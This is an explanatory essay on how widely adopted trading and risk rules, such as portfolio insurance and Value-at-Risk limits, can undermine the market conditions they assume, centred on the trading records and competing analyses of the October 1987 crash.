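# Widely adopted financial risk models that created the conditions they assumed away

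## Four trading and risk rules and what each takes for granted

Banks, pension funds and hedge funds do much of their trading by rule. A rule may fix how many shares to sell after a fall in prices, how much a trading desk may hold, or how fast to work through a large order. Most such rules make sense for a single firm. Some economists argue that certain of them stop working once a large part of the market follows them, because each depends on market conditions that its own users can destroy. The claim has three steps:

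1. A trading or risk rule takes something about the market for granted, for example that there will always be a buyer near the last price.
2. Many firms adopt the rule, or rules so alike that they call for the same trades at the same time.
3. Those trades, added together, make the assumption false.

Danielsson and Shin (2002) discuss the 1987 stock market crash in *Endogenous Risk*. They argue that when a large segment of the market tries to follow one strategy, liquidity (how much traders can sell quickly without moving the price much) falls so far that the strategy no longer works. The title refers to risk that market participants create by reacting to one another, as opposed to risk from outside events. A roulette player faces outside risk because no bet changes where the ball lands, while a poker player's risk also depends on how the other players respond. Danielsson and Shin think risk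 managers have been treating markets like roulette when they are more like poker.

Their other comparison is with the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. When the bridge moved, pedestrians all shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further. Later tests found that the critical number was 156 people. Below that number, extra walkers made little difference, but ten more people above it made the wobble grow sharply. A trial with a hundred people would therefore not have revealed the problem.

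The financial cases involve four rules. Managers following portfolio insurance sold heavily on 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 20 percent in a day. Value-at-Risk limits cap a firm's holdings based on an estimate of its likely losses. They aren't tied to a single date, but critics blame them for making banks sell the same things together whenever markets turn bad. In the week of 6 August 2007, a group of hedge funds that picked shares by mathematical model lost heavily over three days, although the market as a whole was quiet on the first two. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the price of American share-index futures collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The question now comes up for AI because developers could certify many AI systems as safe by checking them against one shared world model, a formal description of the environment,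 and all of those systems would then depend on the same assumptions.

### Some market terms

A futures contract commits two parties to a trade on a later date at a price they agree today. When the contract is on a share index, the parties settle the difference in cash rather than shares. The E-mini, the contract at the centre of the flash crash, is worth $50 times the S&P 500, so a ten-point fall in the index costs the holder $500 per contract. A manager who fears a fall can sell futures instead of the shares, since a gain on the futures will offset the loss on the shares.

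Index arbitrage keeps prices in the two markets in line. When futures become cheap relative to the shares, traders buy the futures and sell the shares. They do the reverse when futures become relatively expensive. Heavy selling of futures can therefore lead to selling on the stock exchange, even if the original seller never trades a share.

Short selling is a way to profit from a falling price. The trader borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. (Someone who owns the share is "long".) A short seller loses money when the price rises, and has to buy the share back to close the position.

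Price impact is the change in price that a given amount of buying or selling causes. It is small in a liquid market and large in an illiquid one. A market's liquidity can change because it consists of other people's willingness to take the other side of a trade, which they can withdraw.

Leverage means borrowing to hold positions larger than one's own capital. In an example from Khandani and Lo (2007), *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, a fund holds $100 million of shares long and $100 million short, and makes $2 million in a day. If the fund put up $100 million of its own capital, it earned 2 percent. Under looser rules it might support the same positions with $25 million, and the same gain would be 8 percent. A $2 million loss would likewise rise from 2 to 8 percent of capital.

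Lenders and exchanges protect themselves by demanding margin, which is collateral against possible losses. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes the rules in futures markets at the time. A trader whose position lost value had to post more margin, within an hour if the demand came during the trading day and before the next opening if it came at the close. Exchanges could also raise margin requirements when prices became volatile. A trader without the cash had to sell something. Selling positions to reduce borrowing is called deleveraging.

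Volatility is the usual size of price movements, and analysts normally measure it as the standard deviation of daily returns. Correlation measures how far two prices move together, from −1 (always opposite) through 0 to 1 (in lockstep). The benefit of diversification depends heavily on correlation, as Glasserman (1999) shows in *Value at Risk (B)* with a portfolio of $10 million in the S&P 500 and $6 million in the Nikkei 225, a Japanese index. Based on September 1999 figures, the daily standard deviations of the two holdings were about $120,000 and $87,000, which sum to roughly $206,000. The standard deviation of the combined portfolio was only about $140,000, because the correlation between the indices was slightly negative, at −0.11. If the correlation had risen to 1, the portfolio's standard deviation would have been the full $206,000, nearly 50% higher, with no change in the holdings.

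### What the rules do and what they need

Portfolio insurance was for large investors who wanted to stay in shares but keep the portfolio's value above a chosen floor. A put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, would do this, but exchanges listed only fairly short-term options, so portfolio insurers imitated one. Computer models calculated the right mix of shares and cash at each price level, and managers sold shares or, more often, index futures as the market fell, then bought them back as it rose. The imitation is accurate only when prices change little between trades. Rubinstein (1988), whose own firm sold the product, listed two preconditions in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*: low transaction costs and continuous prices, meaning prices that move without jumping. He accepted that the crash had undermined both. Even in ordinary times, constant adjustment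 was expensive, so, as Carlson explains, insurers ran their models periodically and traded in batches, which left them exposed to any large move in between. *An Open Letter to AIMR and the Financial Analysts Journal*, a critic's attack on how firms marketed the product, adds assumptions about volatility and interest rates, and quotes an advertisement that promised to "Put a Lock on Market Gains". Danielsson and Shin cite estimates that about $100 billion, around 3 percent of the market's value, was following formal programs before the crash.

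Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the loss that a position should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. Glasserman (1999), in *Value at Risk (A)*, describes it as a percentile of the distribution of profits and losses: a 99% one-day VaR is a loss that should be exceeded on only 1 percent of days, or two or three trading days a year. It gives no indication of how bad those days will be. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), VaR is simply a multiple of the standard deviation, and for 99% the multiple is about 2.33. So for a position of $100 million with daily volatility of 1 percent:

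VaR = 2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million

Suppose the bank has set the desk's limit at that figure, and volatility then doubles to 2 percent. The VaR of the same position rises to $4.66 million. To meet the limit again, the desk must sell half the position, or $50 million, even if it has lost no money and its traders think the assets are a bargain. If volatility instead falls to half a percent, the same limit allows a position of $200 million. The rule is therefore procyclical, meaning that it allows larger positions when markets are calm and forces sales when they become volatile.

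Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) give a formula for the halving in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*. If a firm holds as much as it can while keeping its VaR no larger than its capital, its leverage equals one divided by the VaR per dollar of assets. With the numbers above, leverage is about 43 at 1 percent volatility and about 21 at 2 percent.

A bank that uses a VaR limit estimates volatility from past prices and assumes that its own response to the estimate will not change that volatility. This assumption does little harm when the bank is one among many different ones. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that it may be fine on 99.9 percent of trading days, and that the trouble lies in the remaining 0.1 percent, when many firms hit their limits together and sell the same assets. Some users knew that VaR was suited only to normal markets. Chase's 1998 annual report, which Glasserman quotes,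 describes VaR as measuring risk in "an everyday environment" and leaves abnormal markets to separate stress tests. That division is reasonable for measuring risk, but a VaR limit still applies in abnormal markets, which is when it forces sales.

According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), J.P. Morgan published its internal VaR method in October 1994, along with free data on volatilities and correlations, and the method became the benchmark when the industry had little standardization. Regulators later built VaR into banks' capital requirements. Many firms were therefore estimating risk in similar ways, some of them from the same data.

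Market-neutral quantitative equity funds hold equal amounts of shares long and short and use computer models to choose both. The strategy that Khandani and Lo use as a test case buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners, betting that part of the gap will close. If the whole market drops 3 percent, gains on the short positions should roughly cancel losses on the long ones, and holding hundreds of shares dilutes the risk from any single company. This design removes much of the link between the fund's returns and the market's. Managers assumed that their returns were also unrelated to those of other funds, though nothing in the design ensured it. If another fund has to close similar holdings in a hurry, it sells the shares that both funds own, which pushes their prices down, and buys back the shares that both have shorted, which pushes those prices up. The first fund loses on both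 sides, while the market index may hardly move. This overlap in holdings is called crowding, and Khandani and Lo think that before August 2007 few people realized how far it had gone.

Automated execution and market making took trading volume as a sign of liquidity. A fund that placed a very large sell order all at once would drive the price down, so it gives the order to an algorithm that sells in pieces. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a description of the algorithm behind the big sale of 6 May 2010 from a joint report by the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The algorithm aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next.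 The rule is sensible enough, since a busy market can usually absorb more sales.

But many of the buyers that day were high-frequency traders, firms that trade very often by computer and hold small positions for short times. By the regulators' account in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms together usually built up no more than three or four thousand contracts. Once they had enough, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves and other market makers. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, called this "hot potato volume" in remarks quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Every pass counts as volume, so if the passing lifts the total from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm raises its sales from 900 to 1,800 a minute, even though no new buyer wants to keep the contracts. This case fits the three-step claim less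 neatly than the others because a single fund's algorithm did the selling, while the practice many firms shared was holding small positions for short times.

### What would prove the claim

Users of a rule may sell heavily in a crash without having caused it, because they may be reacting to the same bad news as everyone else. Rubinstein made this argument about the 1987 crash, citing the American trade and budget deficits, the falling dollar and doubts about the market system. Four kinds of evidence would help show whether the users' selling caused a crash, but each has a weakness.

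One is the users' share of the selling. If it was tiny, the claim is doubtful, but the share depends on what one counts. For 19 October 1987, Carlson cites a presidential task force's figure that portfolio insurance made up roughly 40 percent of futures sales by traders other than market makers. Rubinstein puts it at perhaps 12 percent of the dollar change in net sold positions, and doubts that this was substantial.

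Timing helps to separate cause from reaction, since the rule-driven selling must come before the falls it supposedly produced. Daily figures are nearly useless for this because portfolio insurance calls for selling after a fall, so selling and falls would occur together even if the selling had no effect on prices. Finer records can support or weaken the claim. The acting chairman of the CFTC said in 1988 that the trades of large futures holders around 19 October did not match the pattern that a downward spiral between portfolio insurance and index arbitrage would require.

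A comparison with markets where nobody used the rule is stronger evidence. If those markets fell just as far, the rule was not necessary for a fall of that size. But traders react to prices in other markets, so a stock exchange abroad with no portfolio insurers may have dropped because New York did.

The last piece is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. In principle, this can be found by multiplying the users' sales by their price impact and subtracting the result from the actual fall. But price impact measured on a calm day will be too low for a panic. It is also unclear what the same investors would have done without the rule. Some would have held on, but others would have sold by hand or through stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell at a set price), which Danielsson and Shin count as an informal version of the same rule.

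The amount of this evidence varies a good deal between episodes. The funds kept their August 2007 trades secret, so Khandani and Lo had to use a simulated portfolio and public data on hedge funds, and they call their explanation tentative. For the flash crash, Kirilenko and colleagues had regulators' records of regular E-mini trades during stock market hours on that day and the three days before, with an account identifier for every buyer and seller.

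## Trading records of the October 1987 crash

Investigators of the 1987 crash could see which kinds of trader had sold, how much and roughly when. A presidential task force, the CFTC and the SEC all published findings within four months and disagreed about how much portfolio insurance had mattered.

### From option pricing to a selling rule

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option. They reasoned that an investor can match an option's gains and losses by holding the right mix of the underlying share and cash, and adjusting the mix as the price moves. Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, realized in 1976 that a manager could use the same method to replicate a put option that no exchange offered. In the early 1980s he, Mark Rubinstein and John O'Brien founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, which became the main vendor of portfolio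 insurance.

Suppose a client owns $100 million of shares and wants a put that gains 30 cents for every dollar the shares lose. With the put, the client would lose only 70 cents of each dollar. The client can get the same result without the put by keeping $70 million in shares and moving $30 million into cash, or by selling $30 million of index futures. After the market falls, the put would gain more on each further dollar of losses, perhaps 50 cents, so the client's manager has to sell again until only half the original shares are left.

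A simpler version, constant proportion portfolio insurance, needs no option formula. The investor sets a floor, works out how far the portfolio stands above it (the cushion), and keeps a fixed multiple of the cushion in shares. With a portfolio of 100, a floor of 90 and a multiple of five:

Cushion = 100 − 90 = 10

Shares = 5 × 10 = 50, with the other 50 in cash

If share prices fall 10 percent, the shares are worth 45 and the portfolio 95. The cushion is now 5 and the target for shares is 25, so the manager has to sell 20. If prices then drop another 14 percent, the total fall is 22.6 percent, the same as on 19 October. The remaining shares are worth 21.5 and the cash is 70, so the portfolio is worth 91.5, still above the floor of 90. But if prices fall the whole 22.6 percent before the manager can sell anything, the original 50 in shares becomes 38.7 and the portfolio is worth 88.7, which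 is below the floor. With a multiple of five, any sudden fall of more than 20 percent breaches the floor.

The option-based formulas that vendors used required about as much selling. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady commission, found that a typical formula called for selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after the market fell 10 percent.

Selling after falls and buying after rises loses a little money each time, and investors bear those losses instead of paying for a put. The strategy was sold on the claim that the losses would total less than the put's price. A former member of the task force's staff explains in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that this would be true if the market turned out less volatile than option prices implied. He thinks the problem was that the firm and its imitators sold the strategy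 to too many investors. According to Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987), insured assets grew from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion in two years, under a handful of managers that included Wells Fargo, Bankers Trust and Morgan Guaranty. The task force put the total at $60 to $90 billion and thought it had more than quadrupled during 1987.

Even $60 billion was only about 2 percent of the value of American shares. But portfolio insurance also changed what its buyers did before the crash. Pension funds that adopted it typically put more money into shares because they expected to be able to get out quickly. The task force counted this among the reasons for the market's final rise in 1987. It also increased the amount that the funds would later have to sell.

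### Wednesday 14 October to Tuesday 20 October

Two pieces of news started the fall. At 8:30 a.m. New York time on Wednesday, the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than expected. Traders sold dollars and Treasury bonds, and the yield on the 30-year bond rose above 10 percent for the first time in two years, which made shares look less attractive. The same morning, members of a House committee announced a bill to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. Speculators who had bought shares in likely takeover targets began to sell them quickly.

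The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 95 points that day from a little over 2,500. The task force traced a midday drop of 45 points mainly to portfolio insurers selling futures. Their selling reached the stock market through index arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold about $300 million of shares in an hour, almost a quarter of the trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

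Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $530 million of shares on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. The Dow lost another 57 points on Thursday and 108 on Friday. Some options dealers, who could no longer hedge easily in the options market, also sold futures as prices fell, much as portfolio insurers did.

By the weekend the market was down about 10 percent, which meant that the insurers' formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly since Wednesday now learned that it should sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders understood the formulas, so they could see what the insurers still had to sell and could profit by selling first and buying back at lower prices. A few mutual funds also had to raise cash because customers were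 withdrawing money.

On Monday 19 October, sell orders swamped the New York exchange before it opened. Many large stocks didn't trade for the first hour, so the published share indexes still included their Friday prices. Futures had already dropped, so they seemed to be at a record discount to shares. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares to exploit the discount, then found that the shares had opened far lower than the indexes suggested. Around 10:50 a.m. they hurried to buy futures to complete their trades. Futures jumped, and shares rallied for about an hour.

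Sales by portfolio insurers then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. they sold about 10,000 futures contracts, worth $1.3 billion, and $900 million of shares. One institution, which had started the day selling futures, sold shares in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each. Over this period the Dow fell almost 9 percent and futures fell 14.5 percent.

After 2 p.m., many arbitrageurs stopped trading because DOT, the exchange's electronic system for share orders, was so far behind that they couldn't tell what prices they would get. This removed some selling from the stock market, but it also removed important buyers of futures. Portfolio insurers kept selling futures, partly because many had no authority to sell their clients' shares. The futures price fell to 20 index points below the share index. Potential share buyers saw that gap as a sign that shares would fall further,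 or as a reason to think them expensive, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading.

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed down 508 points, or 22.6 percent, and S&P 500 futures closed down 29 percent. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures that day, more than 40 percent of the volume excluding floor traders. Three firms accounted for $2.8 billion of those sales.

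On Tuesday the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash to the financial system, and the stock and futures markets both opened sharply higher. But portfolio insurers sold nearly $900 million of futures in the first hour. The exchange had barred securities firms from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account, so the usual buyers were missing again. Between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. futures fell 27 percent. At their low they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual index was around 1,700.

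At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The task force more or less attributed the rise to the closing of the insurers' market and the fall to its reopening. However, large companies were announcing share buybacks at about the same time, and the CFTC reported that these announcements contributed to the midday rise. The suspension also removed cheap futures as an alternative to buying shares, which could have helped share prices even if nobody had been using portfolio insurance.

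### The illusion of liquidity

The task force concluded that portfolio insurers had acted on an "illusion of liquidity". On a typical day, index futures trading represented about twice the value of the shares traded in New York. A manager who looked at that volume could reasonably think that a few hundred million dollars of sales would hardly move the price. But most of the volume came from people who would soon want to sell again.

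The "locals" were floor traders in Chicago who bought and sold futures for themselves and did much of the market-making. On 19 October they bought about 48,500 contracts and sold nearly as many, adding only about 1,700 contracts, worth some $220 million, to their holdings. The portfolio insurers sold about 33,500 more contracts than they bought. In New York, the specialists (dealers with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular stocks) bought $486 million more in shares than they sold. The task force estimated that the specialists started the day with at most $3 billion of buying power between them.

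The task force estimated that the insurers' formulas called for sales of $20 to $30 billion in less than a week. The figures in its tables show that insurers sold about $14 billion of futures and shares from 14 to 20 October, or $11 billion after subtracting what they bought. (The figures for shares begin on the 15th.) So the crash happened when insurers were making perhaps half of the sales their formulas required. The task force thought that no dealer system could have handled such sales without a dramatic fall in prices.

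On Monday, index arbitrageurs bought about 12,400 futures contracts on balance and passed the pressure on by selling shares. A group the task force calls trading-oriented investors bought another 16,400, worth $1.9 billion, and were small net sellers of shares. Their futures purchases fit poorly with the task force's account, which blames them for selling ahead of the portfolio insurers. The totals don't rule that out, because a trader who sells early and buys back late would leave this sort of record. But they do show that the group as a whole was absorbing sales on the worst day.

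### The CFTC's case against a cascade

The CFTC staff's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988) found no support for the widely held view that a "cascade" caused the crash. In a cascade, portfolio insurers sell futures after a fall, futures become cheap relative to shares, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares, share prices drop, and the insurers have to sell again. The report tested this explanation against trading data from 16 firms, including the securities firms most active in index arbitrage, and attributed the selling to a massive change in how investors saw the market.

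For Monday morning, the staff built an index from S&P 500 stocks that were trading almost continuously, to remove Friday's stale prices. At 10 a.m., futures were at a discount of 10 to 12 points to the published index, but the discount to the corrected index was close to zero. The staff argued that there was therefore nothing to set off a cascade, and that sophisticated firms were unlikely to have traded heavily on a discount that didn't exist.

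The task force describes arbitrageurs selling shares because of a false price, and the CFTC's own data show that they sold 13.7 million in the first hour, more than a third of their total for the day. However, the mistake also led to a rush to buy futures and an hour's rally, which does not fit well with a cascade.

The timing evidence is stronger. The CFTC counted futures sales by portfolio insurers and other institutional hedgers and listed them alongside share sales. "Other programs" in the table are orders to sell a whole basket of shares without buying futures.

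| Time on 19 October | Futures sold by hedgers (contracts) | Shares sold in index arbitrage (millions) | Shares sold in other programs (millions) | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00–11:30 a.m. | about 4,000 | under 2 | 4.9 | rising |
| 11:30 a.m.–noon | about 1,600 | under 2 | 3.1 | futures falling sharply |
| Noon–12:30 p.m. | about 2,800 | 3.4 | 4.8 | futures steadier |
| 1:00–2:00 p.m. | about 4,500 | 8.5 | 13.1 | falling, especially after 1:30 |
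| 3:00–3:30 p.m. | about 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.8 | plunging |

Hedgers sold the most futures during a half hour when prices were rising and the fewest during the final plunge. If these sales had been driving prices minute by minute, one would expect heavier selling during the plunge than during the rise.

The timing argument is weaker when the insurers' share sales are counted along with their futures sales. About 40 million of the 52 million shares sold in "other programs" that day were portfolio insurance that managers had moved out of the futures market, including nearly all of those sold between 1 and 2 p.m. Together with index arbitrage, these sales made up about 42 percent of trading in S&P 500 shares during that hour, by the CFTC's percentages. The second half of the hour was one of the three steepest stretches of the day's decline.

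The final plunge is harder to judge. Index arbitrage had faded by then, so it was no longer transmitting much selling pressure between the futures and stock markets, which counts against a cascade in the strict sense. But other programs sold 6.5 million shares in the last half hour, about 17 percent of trading in S&P 500 shares, and a sale lowers prices more when buyers have withdrawn. The CFTC staff reasoned this way about Tuesday morning, when hedgers' net sales were only 3,300 contracts, compared with 11,900 on Monday morning. The staff thought the smaller sales had a greater effect on futures prices because arbitrageurs had almost stopped buying. The same reasoning applies to late Monday, when arbitrageurs were also pulling out.

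The staff also argued that a purely mechanical fall should have reversed once the selling stopped. A week later, on 26 October, the Dow was only 55 points above its Monday close. It ended the year at 1,940, having recovered less than a quarter of its losses since the start of October. Prices stayed low after the insurers had finished selling, which is good evidence that investors had lowered their view of what shares were worth.

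The fraction recovered depends on the starting point. Measured against Monday's 508-point fall alone, the rise to 1,940 recovered about 40 percent. Much of that came quickly, as the Dow dropped 11.2 percent in the last hour on Monday and opened 12.1 percent higher on Tuesday. The late drop on Monday looks like a temporary collapse on top of a lasting decline. A lasting decline does not prove that the selling was harmless, because a crash can frighten people into valuing shares less. If portfolio insurance had helped to inflate prices beforehand, there was also no reason for them to recover fully.

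CFTC staff also interviewed fund managers and found that many had departed from their formulas. One manager sold futures until it hit the exchange's position limit, and a large pension fund client then cancelled its program. The pension fund later told the manager to continue selling, and had hedged half its portfolio by the end of the month. Another fund stopped selling around noon on Monday because selling at such low futures prices would have made the insurance much more expensive. A third sold some shares but refused to sell futures. A small fund completed most of its planned sales on Monday, then bought futures on Tuesday and cut its hedge from 85 to 40 percent of its portfolio.

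The CFTC saw this as evidence against a lockstep selling spiral, and it is, because managers overruled the formula when following it became too costly. But their reasons fit the claim that the rule stops working once too many people follow it. They had paid for a strategy that depended on selling futures at close to the value of the shares, and they couldn't do so when they needed to.

The SEC took a middle position. Its chairman ordered a full study two days after the crash (Ruder, 1988). The resulting staff report, *The October 1987 Market Break* (SEC, 1988), said that futures and the strategies built on them were not the sole cause of the decline but had significantly accelerated and worsened it. In this view, bad news and changed expectations started the selling, and portfolio insurance and index arbitrage then concentrated it into short periods, when dealers had too little capital and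 information to cope.

### Why the percentages differ

An SEC commissioner, Grundfest (1988), joked that the conflicting analyses called to mind Zatoichi, the blind samurai of Japanese films. Some of the conflict is only arithmetic. All of these shares describe 19 October:

| Sales counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' futures sales (task force) | Futures sales by identified traders, without locals | 43% |
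| The same sales | All S&P 500 futures volume | 21% |
| Futures sales by insurers and other hedgers (CFTC) | All S&P 500 futures volume | 20% |
| The same sales, minus purchases | All S&P 500 futures volume | 17% |
| Insurers' sales of futures and shares (task force) | All trading in both markets | about 15% |

The largest figure, 43 percent, excludes trades by locals and the roughly one-fifth of volume that the task force couldn't attribute to anyone. Leaving out the locals makes sense because a local who buys a contract and resells it two minutes later adds to the volume without relieving anyone of risk for long. Counting such trades would understate the insurers' importance among investors who wanted to get out of the market. But the figure covers only futures, and investors sold about as much in shares, so it is misleading if read as a share of all selling.

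Gross sales measure how much the insurers traded. Subtracting their purchases gives net sales, which measure how much risk other people had to take over from them and are closer to what moves prices. The CFTC's net figure of about 28,000 contracts is lower than the 33,500 in the task force's tables mainly because the CFTC subtracted about 4,800 contracts of purchases, while the task force subtracted fewer than 1,000.

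These numbers don't measure how much of the crash portfolio insurance caused. If insurers made 20 percent of the sales, prices would not necessarily have fallen 20 percent less without them. The last few sales, made when there are almost no buyers, can move the price far more than sales of the same size in the morning.

The CFTC staff grouped trades into half hours because some recorded times were imprecise and most showed when a customer's order was entered, which could be well before the trade. Portfolio insurers could trade, arbitrageurs could respond and insurers could trade again within the same half hour, and the totals would not show who had moved first.

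The records also don't show why anyone sold. If a hedge fund sold because it expected portfolio insurers to sell, the records show only a sale by a hedge fund, so the insurers' own trades may understate their influence. *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reported that people in the market thought the anticipation of this selling was important, as well as the selling itself. It added that most market experts saw several causes and thought it would be difficult to isolate any one of them. The GAO deferred its own final conclusions.

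Counting all of the insurers' sales also overstates the effect of portfolio insurance. Fund managers told the CFTC that they would have sold shares if they had not been able to hedge with futures. Some of the sales attributed to insurers would therefore have happened anyway, perhaps more slowly, but records of completed trades don't show how many.

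## Surveys, foreign markets and price-impact estimates: how much of 1987 the selling explains

Economists also used a survey of investors, the falls in other countries' stock markets and estimates of price impact to judge how much of the crash the insurers' selling explains.

### Would they have sold anyway?

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, surveyed American investors right after the crash and heard from 605 wealthy individuals and 284 institutions. Among the institutions, 5.5 percent said they used portfolio insurance and 10.2 percent had some form of stop-loss policy. About 10 percent of the individuals said they had a stop-loss policy.

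Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, argued that portfolio insurance mostly formalised an old habit of selling as prices fall. Investors already knew that selling shares reduces risk, and Leland had written in 1980 that rules of thumb like "cut your losses" came close to the optimal strategy for some investors. If the institutions that bought portfolio insurance would have sold into a falling market anyway, the insurers' share of trading overstates the product's effect. Shiller added that a known formula might even help, because other traders could anticipate the selling and buy.

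The survey is weak evidence for this. If all 284 institutions answered the question, 5.5 percent is about 16 of them, and the survey gave a small endowment the same weight as a giant pension fund. Three firms made most of the portfolio insurers' futures sales on 19 October. It's also unclear whether the 5.5 percent are part of the 10.2 percent. If they are, more than half of the institutions with a stop-loss policy were using portfolio insurance, which is not a small part. Business Insider's *Most people got the cause of Black Monday's stock market crash wrong* quotes later remarks in which Shiller described the groups as separate and said that twice as many institutions used traditional stop-loss orders as used portfolio insurance.

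Shiller's view fits what fund managers told the CFTC, that they would have sold shares if they hadn't had futures. But it doesn't explain why pension funds put more money into shares once they had portfolio insurance. If the insurance had been only a new name for an old habit, the funds would have had no reason to buy the extra shares, and they would have had less to sell.

Shiller himself allowed that portfolio insurance may have been a fad whose publicity made stop-loss selling more popular. A database of business periodicals had one reference to the product in 1983, six in 1985 and 41 in 1986, although drafts of the Black–Scholes paper had been circulating since 1972. If he was right, the product did add to the selling, but more through its publicity than through the mathematics behind it.

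Shiller's preferred explanation was that investors in 1987 were unusually ready to believe in a crash. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions recalled thinking or talking about 1929 in the few days before 19 October. But they answered after the crash, when 1929 was an obvious comparison. Shiller conceded that nobody had measured such psychological factors well enough to show how much they mattered.

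### Twenty-three stock markets

Portfolio insurance was used almost entirely in the United States, but the crash was international. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 fell more than 20 percent that month. In local currencies, the American fall was the fifth smallest. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls than countries without it. Bertero and Mayer, in *Structure and Performance*, also studied 23 countries and found no general evidence that the differences between them came from how their markets were organised, although trading halts and capital controls may have slowed dealing in some places.

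Roll's best predictor of how far a market fell in October was its beta, meaning how strongly it had moved with a world index from 1981 until the month before the crash. Markets with high betas fell furthest. Once he took beta into account, the trading arrangements hardly mattered.

The timing also seemed to clear the American portfolio insurers, because the steep falls on 19 October began in Asian markets other than Japan, spread to parts of Europe, then reached North America and finally Japan. But Asian markets open first every day, and when they opened that Monday, New York had already fallen about 10 percent since Wednesday. Bruce Jacobs, a money manager and long-standing critic of portfolio insurance, makes this point in *The World According to Bruce Jacobs*, an interview with Kolman (2000). He says it was the largest three-day fall in American shares since Germany overran continental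 Europe in the Second World War. The insurers had been selling throughout those three days.

Evidence from Japan supports Jacobs's account of which way the crash spread. In *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1988) surveyed Japanese institutions, found that the drop in American share prices was the main thing on their minds, and concluded that events in the United States were the proximate cause of the Japanese crash.

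Local troubles may help explain why most other markets fell further than the one where the crash started. London reached its low on 9 November, 34 percent below its 5 October level, while New York and Tokyo had shown little net change for two weeks. The Bank of England's *The equity market crash* partly attributes London's decline to unfounded rumours that two market makers were in difficulty and to worries that private investors would default. A sale of shares in the oil company BP at the end of October added to the uncertainty.

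Roll's comparison is weaker than it looks because the 23 markets did not move independently. Beta predicts how far a market will follow a worldwide fall, whether the fall starts with economic news or with futures sales in Chicago. The Japanese survey has a similar weakness, since investors in Tokyo could react to American prices without knowing why those prices had dropped. Roll's figures do show that a market could fall more than 20 percent without any portfolio insurers of its own.

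### The inventors' defence and Jacobs's attack

Leland and Rubinstein argued from the size of the sales. In *Comments on the Market Crash* (1988) they pointed out that portfolio insurance sales on 19 October came to 0.2 percent of the value of American shares, or one share in 500. If those sales caused a 20 percent fall, the elasticity of demand for shares would be:

0.2% ÷ 20% = 0.01

In other words, if the price fell 1 percent, investors would hold only 0.01 percent more shares. That seemed absurd for one of the most liquid markets in the world. Merton Miller, another financial economist, made much the same objection.

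The calculation treats every shareholder as a possible buyer, but most shareholders do not have cash ready to buy more at short notice. Leland and Rubinstein recognised this in the same article. They thought two theories of the crash were plausible, a panic and a few very large sellers, and wrote that accepting either would mean rejecting the standard model of markets. They wanted new models that allowed for the limited number of investors available at any one time.

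Rubinstein had already accepted that two of portfolio insurance's preconditions, low transaction costs and continuous prices, did not hold in the crash. He maintained that most programs still kept their clients above the promised minimum, though many did worse than expected. Jacobs disagreed, and in a 1997 article about Jacobs's forthcoming book, Burr reports him saying that portfolio insurance "universally failed to protect its floors". Rubinstein thought results depended more on how much of a portfolio was already hedged when the crash came than on how much the manager traded during it, and that cautious programs, with perhaps half the portfolio hedged, probably did best. Even by his account, the protection came from earlier sales, although the product's selling point was that managers could keep adjusting as prices fell.

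Derivatives Strategy's *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000) records an in-person debate between the two men that year. Rubinstein recalled that when he and Leland first discussed the idea in 1976, one of them asked, "Gee, what happens if everybody wants to do this?" He said they expected markets to become more volatile, which he did not consider a bad thing, but did not expect a crash. He complained that Jacobs's book had him "admitting" such things, as if he were ashamed of them. He also said the firm tried announcing its trades a couple of hours in advance but found that rules prohibited it.

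Jacobs bases his case on how one-sided the insurers' trading was. He told Kolman that they sold 16 times as much as they bought in the futures market and four times as much in the stock market, and that no other group was selling so heavily in both. Completing the sales their formulas required would have taken at least four days' worth of trading volume. He saw no economic cause for the crash, since the economy kept growing afterwards.

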